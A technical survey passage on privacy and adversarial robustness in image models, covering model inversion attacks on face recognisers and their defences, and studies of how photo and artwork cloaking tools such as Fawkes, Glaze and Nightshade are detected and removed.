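Torp and colleagues propose that reconstruction works when a recogniser relies on visible features, such as the shape of the nose, and fails when the recogniser relies on non-robust features.

To test this, they used AutoAttack to measure the robust accuracy of undefended networks and of networks defended with BiDO, MID or TL-DMI. MID limits the information in the feature vector, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on the private photographs. At the usual budget of 8/255, none of the networks had a robust accuracy above 0.4 per cent, so the comparison relies on much smaller budgets. The next table uses a budget of 0.0005, about an eighth of one level on the 0–255 scale.

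| Network | Reconstructions matched to the right person | Robust accuracy at 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 0.0% |

A formula based on clean accuracy and on robust accuracy at three tiny perturbation budgets closely predicted the attack's success across 18 networks (R² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). But a close fit is easier to get with five fitted coefficients and only 18 networks, and some of the coefficients were very uncertain. The formula also failed for defences that interfere with the gradients the attack follows.

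Better evidence comes from an experiment that deliberately changed what the network learned. Anti-adversarial training minimises

loss(θ, x, y) + λ · loss(θ, x + δ, y′),

where y′ is a randomly chosen other person and δ is a tiny perturbation that pushes the network towards y′. Adversarial training would teach the network to ignore δ, but this method rewards it for answering y′. The network therefore learns to rely on patterns that people cannot see.

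Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and randomly chose five for this treatment. Reconstruction succeeded 84 per cent of the time without it and 6.5 per cent of the time with it. In their main tests, a network trained this way was still 93.9 per cent accurate on clean photographs. But changes of at most 0.003 levels per pixel value, far too small for an ordinary image file to store, reduced this to 11.9 per cent.

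### When the attack adapts

The random assignment shows that the training method caused the drop, but the network may still contain the likeness. The new training also changes the gradients that the attack follows, so the attack may have got stuck before recovering it. Defences against adversarial examples often appeared to work for this reason.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) made the attack's initial steps ten times as large and replaced its loss. One replacement gives the target person a weight of about 1.05 instead of 1 and every other person a slightly negative weight. With the ordinary loss, the slope with respect to the target's score is p − 1, where p is the model's probability for the target, so the slope vanishes as p approaches 1. With the new weights it is about p − 1.05, so the search still has a slope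 to follow when p is close to 1.

They also judged the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier, because an ordinary one might miss a visible likeness or respond to invisible patterns. The table shows the share of reconstructions matched to the right person.

| Target network | Standard attack | Adapted attack | Standard attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
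| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

NegLS makes the recogniser overconfident, which leaves the standard attack with little gradient to follow. The adapted attack recovered most of the faces that NegLS had seemed to protect. But on a second collection of celebrity photographs, the success rate against NegLS rose only from 34.0 to 35.9 per cent, so the size of the improvement depends on the data.

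Even which of the two networks appears to leak more depends on the evaluator. The adversarially trained network seems to leak about half as much as the undefended one according to the ordinary evaluator, but about twice as much according to the robust one. Smith and colleagues don't treat either result as the truth. A third measure, the distance in another recogniser's feature space, is consistent with the ordinary evaluator. Under the strongest attack, the undefended network's reconstructions were closer to the real faces (0.71) than the adversarially trained network's (0.83). The claim that adversarial training makes faces easier to reconstruct therefore depends heavily on the evaluator, and human judgements would be a better test.

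### How much the wider relationship explains

Smith and colleagues then tested whether robustness also predicts reconstruction for 32 networks that were not used to derive the original formula, including some trained with the gradient-suppressing defences and some with adversarial training. The original formula predicted poorly, with an R² of 0.317. With new coefficients, adapted attacks and the robust evaluator, R² rose to 0.740.

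| How they fitted and tested the formula | R² on the 32 unseen networks | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Published coefficients, standard attack | 0.317 | 34 |
| New coefficients, standard attack | 0.598 | 28 |
| New coefficients, adapted attacks | 0.655 | 21 |
| New coefficients, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16 |
| New coefficients, both changes | 0.740 | 16 |

About two thirds of the increase came from calculating new coefficients, before any change to the attack or the evaluator. These were calculated from 16 networks that were either undefended or used one of the three original defences. For these 16 networks, the fit worsened from 0.818 with the standard attack and evaluator to 0.672 with both changes.

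The second study therefore both extends and weakens the earlier claim. Gradient-suppressing defences no longer look like clear exceptions, since much of their apparent privacy came from failed attacks. But the near-perfect fit of 0.95 did not hold, and the standard attack had also underestimated leakage for the defences used to calculate it. The coefficient for the smallest budget changed from positive to negative, so the first study's estimates of how much robustness is lost for each point of privacy gained do not hold in the second.

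Smith and colleagues suggest that the attack works better on robust networks because it can only make changes that the generator can produce, and the gradients of robust networks tend to point towards visible changes. To test this, they measured how much of each gradient lay in directions that the generator could follow. This measure explained little of the variation among unseen networks (R² = 0.085), so it predicts reconstruction much less well than robustness does.

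### Privacy or a failed attack

Anti-adversarial training withstood the adapted attacks, but these were general attacks, not ones designed to defeat it. An attacker could, for example, ask the defended recogniser to label many public photographs of faces, train a robust copy on its answers and reconstruct faces from the copy. Until such attacks have also failed, the low figure shows only that the network resists known attacks, not that there is a limit on what it reveals. DP-SGD limits what any attacker can learn, although the limit may be weak for a person with many photographs in the data.

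The evidence also comes mostly from face recognisers, which suit this attack unusually well because each class is one person and good face generators are easy to obtain. Torp and colleagues tested their defence on photographs of dogs too, but a typical picture of a breed reveals nothing about any particular dog. The same is true of a typical cat from a CIFAR-10 network. Even for faces, the attack recovers a likeness of the person rather than an exact training photograph.

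Both studies come from the same group, and the second reuses many of the networks trained for the first, so they are not independent confirmations. Torp and colleagues do cite earlier support from Mejia and colleagues (2019), who found that inversion attacks on small pictures, which had previously failed, succeeded against adversarially trained networks.

The conflict between privacy and robustness may be harder to avoid for model inversion than for membership inference. Better generalisation can reduce membership leaks, because a membership attack would fail if a robust network treated unseen pictures exactly like those in its training data. Better generalisation would not stop model inversion, because a recogniser that relies on visible features can still guide a generator to produce a likeness of a person's face.

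Even a perfect defence against reconstruction would not stop a simpler attack. Someone who wants to know which person a class represents can run the recogniser on photographs of likely candidates and see which ones it assigns to that class. This will often work on any recogniser accurate enough to be useful.

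## Altering photographs so that machines cannot use them

People can also use the fragility of networks to protect themselves, by adding a cloak, a layer of barely visible noise, to a photograph or artwork before they publish it. They may want to keep an existing recogniser from identifying a face, make a recogniser that a company later trains on the altered photographs less accurate, or stop an image generator from copying an artist's style.

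### Hiding from a recogniser already in use

An online photo service can run face recognition on the pictures its customers store. Rajabi, Bobba and colleagues (2021), in *On the (Im)Practicality of Adversarial Perturbation for Image Privacy*, designed cloaks for customers who know nothing about the service's network and cannot query it. The customer trains three small networks instead and looks for one perturbation δ that fools all of them on many photographs:

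minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (sum of f over all photographs and networks)

Here f is a version of the Carlini and Wagner term, which is low when a network confidently gives a wrong answer. Because δ is the same for every photograph, the customer needs to keep only one perturbation to recover the originals.

Computing δ took 13 hours on a desktop computer, using 200 photographs of ten celebrities. Clarifai, a commercial recogniser, identified 87.25 per cent of unaltered celebrity faces. It identified 37 per cent when the cloak was applied at twice its computed strength, and fewer than 6 per cent at three times the strength. People can see a cloak this strong, but they still recognise the face.

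Using the same δ in every picture is also a weakness. Because the cloak stays the same while the faces change, the service can estimate the cloak from what the pictures have in common and remove much of it. Estimating the cloak from only ten pictures and removing it this way raised Clarifai's recognition rate to about 70 per cent.

Rajabi and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, which overlays each photograph with a scrambled mixture of unrelated pictures. A secret key determines the mixture, so every photograph gets a different one and only the owner can easily remove it. At suitable settings, Clarifai recognised fewer than 7 per cent of the faces it had identified before. Retraining on overlaid pictures helped only partly. In a test with 200 classes of everyday images, a retrained network classified 32.1 per cent of overlaid pictures correctly, compared with 68.5 per cent of ordinary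 ones. Neither method has a provable guarantee.

Similar cloaks can hide where someone took a photograph, such as a hospital or a place of worship. In *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection*, Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues (2020) note that such cloaks often fail against classifiers they were not designed to fool, or after JPEG compression. Their method picks a random classifier and a random kind of image processing at each gradient step, so that the cloak does not depend too heavily on any one.

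### Spoiling what a future recogniser learns

Nobody can cloak the pictures taken by a stalker or a security camera. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, therefore tried to corrupt the photographs from which a recogniser learns a person's face. For each photograph x that a user wants to publish, their tool solves

minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(x_T), keeping the visible change below a limit ρ

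where Φ gives the feature vector that a face-recognition network computes, and x_T is a photograph of someone who looks very different. The limit ρ applies to a measure of visual similarity, not to an L∞ or L2 norm.

Many recognisers store a feature vector for every labelled photograph and give a new face the name attached to the nearest stored vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vector is a single number. Alice's real photographs have values near 0, her cloaked ones are at 10, and Bob's are at 4. A security camera's picture of Alice lands near 0, which is closer to 4 than to 10, so the recogniser identifies her as Bob. But if the company uses another network, which puts the cloaked photographs at 1, the recogniser identifies her as Alice. The cloak also fails if the company has even one uncloaked photograph of her.

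Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95 per cent of the time, and every time in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. It still worked more than 80 per cent of the time when half of a user's training photographs were uncloaked, with the help of a fake identity added to the training data. They acknowledged that users rarely control every picture of themselves, because friends, employers and newspapers also publish them.

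Another approach tries to make pictures useless for training altogether. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced error-minimising noise, which lowers the training loss instead of raising it:

choose θ and δ to minimise loss(θ, x + δ, y)

If the loss is already low, the network learns little about what the picture shows. The noise acts much like a planted non-robust feature, because it predicts the label in the training data but is absent from new pictures. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such patterns, and *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that it breaks this protection. The paper proposes computing the noise with the trainer's adversarial perturbations included, so that the loss stays low even after the worst perturbation within a size limit. This makes the noise harder to ignore, but only for training methods like the one it was designed to counter.

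### Protecting an artist's style

A text-to-image generator can learn to imitate an artist through fine-tuning, a short period of further training, on a few of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presented a cloak meant to prevent this. The tool uses a style-transfer program to redraw an artwork x in another style, producing a picture x_T with much the same content. Then, in a similar way to Fawkes, it alters x so that its feature vector moves towards that of x_T, while limiting the visible change. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the tool picks a target style different enough from the artist's own to offer protection, but not so different that the cloak becomes conspicuous.

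In the developers' own evaluation, people judged mimicry successful in 6 per cent of cases when the generator had learned from cloaked art, compared with 96 per cent when it had learned from unprotected art.

Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage the generator itself by training it to associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts. According to the LightShed project, people had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times by 2025. The project's researchers later defeated the protection that both tools provide.

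### Why protection may lapse

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaks cannot give lasting protection, because the user has to act first. Their argument has four premises:

- (a) A user publishes a picture once and cannot change the copies that others have collected.
- (b) The company chooses its network and training method afterwards, and the user cannot see them.
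- (c) Some later choice will defeat the cloak. The company can train on cloaked pictures, clean the pictures first, or wait for a network that the cloak does not fool.
- (d) A face changes slowly, so a picture remains useful for years.

If all four hold, a cloak that works today may later fail for every picture already collected, and a better cloak cannot protect those pictures.

The order is reversed for someone who wears specially printed glasses in front of a camera, because the operator has already chosen a network and the wearer can adapt to it. But the argument also applies to the photographs in online storage that Rajabi and colleagues wanted to protect, because the service can run next year's recogniser on them.

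Premise (c) is the one that needs testing. It requires much less of the company than robustness in the usual sense, because the recogniser only has to withstand the perturbation already in the picture, not the worst one within a budget. The modest robust accuracy of today's best networks therefore gives the user little reassurance.

### Tests of face cloaks

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool called LowKey on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all the training photographs of one person at a time, measured how often a recogniser failed to identify that person in new, unaltered pictures, and averaged the results over 20 people. The cloaks worked fairly well against an ordinary recogniser, which failed on 55 to 77 per cent of the new pictures of cloaked users, compared with 8 per cent for people without cloaks.

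They then ran the public tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the recogniser to give cloaked and uncloaked pictures of the same person similar feature vectors. Its error rate for cloaked users fell to that of the average user. A separate network learned to detect cloaked photographs with 99.8 per cent precision and recall. Detection could harm users, for example if the police took an interest in people who try to avoid recognition.

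A company may not even need to know about the cloaks to defeat them. Cloaks from the original Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only of the network they were computed against. Version 1.0, from April 2021, raised the error rate of its target network to 100 per cent and worked against several others, but failed against MagFace, a newer face-recognition network, and a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against the fine-tuned CLIP.

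These results are weaker evidence about future networks than they seem. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP in the same month as LowKey, so the failures mainly show that a cloak may not transfer to other networks of its own time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly on ImageNet, computing adversarial examples against four networks that were among the best around 2015. The examples also fooled other networks of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

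Updating a cloak did little for people who had used the old version. Version 1.0 of Fawkes had fooled one network every time, but that network's error rate was only 6 per cent when half of a user's photographs carried the new cloak and half the original. The old photographs were enough to identify the person, much as a single uncloaked one can be. Most adults also have uncloaked pictures online from before these tools existed, and a company could train on those.

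The experiments used carefully prepared photographs and only one cloaked user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. But they counted only the recogniser's top match, whereas the police might accept a list of 50 candidates.

### Tests of tools for artists

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned a generator on 18 cloaked pictures and used it to generate pictures of ten subjects. Five people then compared each result with one from a generator trained on the unprotected originals. They would choose the picture based on cloaked art half the time if the cloak had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

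The Glaze developers' own figures imply that a picture based on cloaked art would win at most 10 per cent of comparisons with one based on unprotected art. It could win only if it mimicked the artist successfully, which happened in 6 per cent of cases, or if the picture based on unprotected art failed to, which happened in 4 per cent. Hönig and colleagues measured 30 per cent without trying to remove the cloak, just by using a common fine-tuning program instead of the developers' own.

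They then cleaned the cloaked pictures with publicly available image tools. With the best cleaning method, the median across artists rose above 40 per cent for each of the three cloaks. The method worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2 per cent) and contemporary ones (43.5 per cent), so it did not depend on the generator having already learned a famous style. However, protection varied widely between artists, and an artist could not tell in advance how well it would work.

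The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that exposes weaknesses in these tools. Artists might notice differences that the workers missed. But potential customers are usually not artists either, and mimicry that satisfies them can take work away from artists.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a network to recognise and remove cloaks. Since the cloaking tools are public, they could produce as many training pictures as they needed. The network detected 99.98 per cent of pictures treated with Nightshade and raised no false alarms on untreated ones. It also worked on other cloaks, including Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* found that Glaze leaves similar patterns in different pictures, which is consistent with this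 result. An artist who only wants to stay out of a training set would be satisfied if companies discarded cloaked pictures, but a company that can remove the cloak has no need to discard the picture.

### Cleaning with general-purpose models

By 2026, removing a cloak no longer required a specially built method. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary image-editing models against six protection schemes. One of these, UnGANable, prevents face-editing software from reproducing a person's face. Among pictures it had successfully protected, the share of reproduced faces that matched the right person rose from 0 to 77.8 per cent after cleaning with a newer editing model. An older model reached 63.3 per cent, so this cloak became weaker as the models improved, as premise (c) predicts. Simple smoothing also reached 63.3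 per cent, which suggests that the cloak was already fragile.

For Mist, they fine-tuned a generator on 19 cleaned pictures by Van Gogh and used CLIP to identify the style of its output. Van Gogh was among CLIP's three most likely artists for 74.6 per cent of the generated pictures, compared with 1.3 per cent without cleaning, but CLIP ranked him first for only 4.1 per cent. Automated measures of style are less reliable than human judges, and the generator could probably imitate Van Gogh's style already. The study by Hönig and colleagues is therefore better evidence about living artists.

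Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build two protections that would withstand their cleaning method by including the cleaning model when computing the perturbation, but the cleaning still removed both.

*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) describes a method that needs no training and removes cloaks from portraits by treating the face and the background differently. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) proposes counting a cloak as successful only if it still disrupts editing after whoever wants to edit the photograph has chosen both a cleaning method and an editing model. This test could be harder, because the cleaning methods are not designed to defeat a particular cloak.

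Newer cloaks survive light processing better. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) measures how closely a generator fine-tuned on someone's photographs reproduces that person's face, so lower values mean better protection.

| Cloak | Face similarity, original files | Face similarity after JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.420 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.408 |
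| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.399 |
| MetaCloak | 0.321 | 0.338 |
| PDM, the new method | 0.070 | 0.123 |

Compression removes about 95 per cent of PhotoGuard's effect but only about 12 per cent of PDM's. Websites often compress pictures automatically, so a cloak like PhotoGuard can fail without anyone trying to remove it. PDM's training rewards perturbations that survive such processing. But when a large image model regenerated the picture, every method, including PDM, lost most of its protection.

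### What the developers reply

The developers of these tools accept that the protection can stop working. Glaze's developers call it "not a permanent solution" and hope it will help artists until laws and regulations catch up. They keep the program's code secret to make it harder to design attacks tailored to it, and warn that it gives little protection to styles that image generators have already learned.

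The Glaze team disagree with Hönig and colleagues about what follows from this. In their reply, they compare their tool to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. They released version 2.1 in response to the study and expect artists to cloak their pictures again when necessary. The comparison holds for new work, but not for pictures that someone has already downloaded, because updating the cloak does not change those copies.

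The team also found that cleaning often damages a picture, especially faces and detailed textures, so removing the cloak also removes some of the style. This may explain part of the variation between artists. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) offers a tool that predicts, before an artwork is posted, whether any available cloak will protect it well enough. If none will, the artist can decide not to post it. The prediction cannot account for cleaning methods that do not exist yet.

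Another reply is that a cloak only has to make copying more expensive. Nightshade's developers told artists that its purpose is to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", as MediaNama (2024) reported. A company that collects billions of pictures may not bother to clean them for the sake of a few cloaked ones, particularly if a more robust network is less accurate on everyone else's pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested whether a system could resist cloaks without losing accuracy. They ran an accurate recogniser first and used a robust one only when the first was unsure, which happened with fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary pictures. The combination was at least as accurate as the first recogniser alone and still resisted the cloaks.

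Extra work is more likely to deter a company that collects pictures indiscriminately than a forger who wants one artist's style and has only a few dozen pictures to clean. Shawn Shan, who helped develop all three Chicago tools, told The Markup (2023) that artists have so little power that anything helps. Radiya-Dixit et al. and Hönig et al. worry that cloaking could backfire, because people who trust it will publish pictures they would otherwise have kept private. None of these tests measured how often that happens, although the net benefit of an imperfect cloak depends on it.

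### Chosen noise against other inferences

The same idea can protect data other than pictures. From the scores that people give to mobile apps, for example, a classifier can often infer which city they live in. Jia and Gong (2019), in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, describe a defence called AttriGuard, which works in two steps:

1. The defender trains a classifier of its own. For every possible city, it looks for a small change to the user's ratings that makes this classifier answer with that city.
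2. It picks one of these changes at random. The probabilities are as close as possible to a chosen target, such as equal chances for all cities, without altering the ratings by more than an agreed amount on average.

Because the choice is random, the defender does not need to know where the user really lives. The method relies on the changes transferring to the attacker's classifier. In a test on real ratings, changing an average of at most four scores per user reduced the accuracy of several attacks, including some that took the defence into account, by 75 per cent.

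A company could similarly alter the probabilities that its network returns so that a membership classifier guesses wrongly. But if the network's answers stay the same, this does not protect against membership attacks that use only those answers.

Differential privacy would require much larger changes to the ratings, because it must make any two users' records hard to tell apart, whatever the attacker wants to learn. In return, it limits how accurate any attacker can be. With ε_DP = 1 for the whole record and δ_DP = 0, an attacker guessing between two equally likely values of a trait would be right at most e/(e + 1), or 73 per cent, of the time. AttriGuard sets no such limit, so a better classifier might still infer the city, and the altered ratings may reveal other traits as clearly as before.
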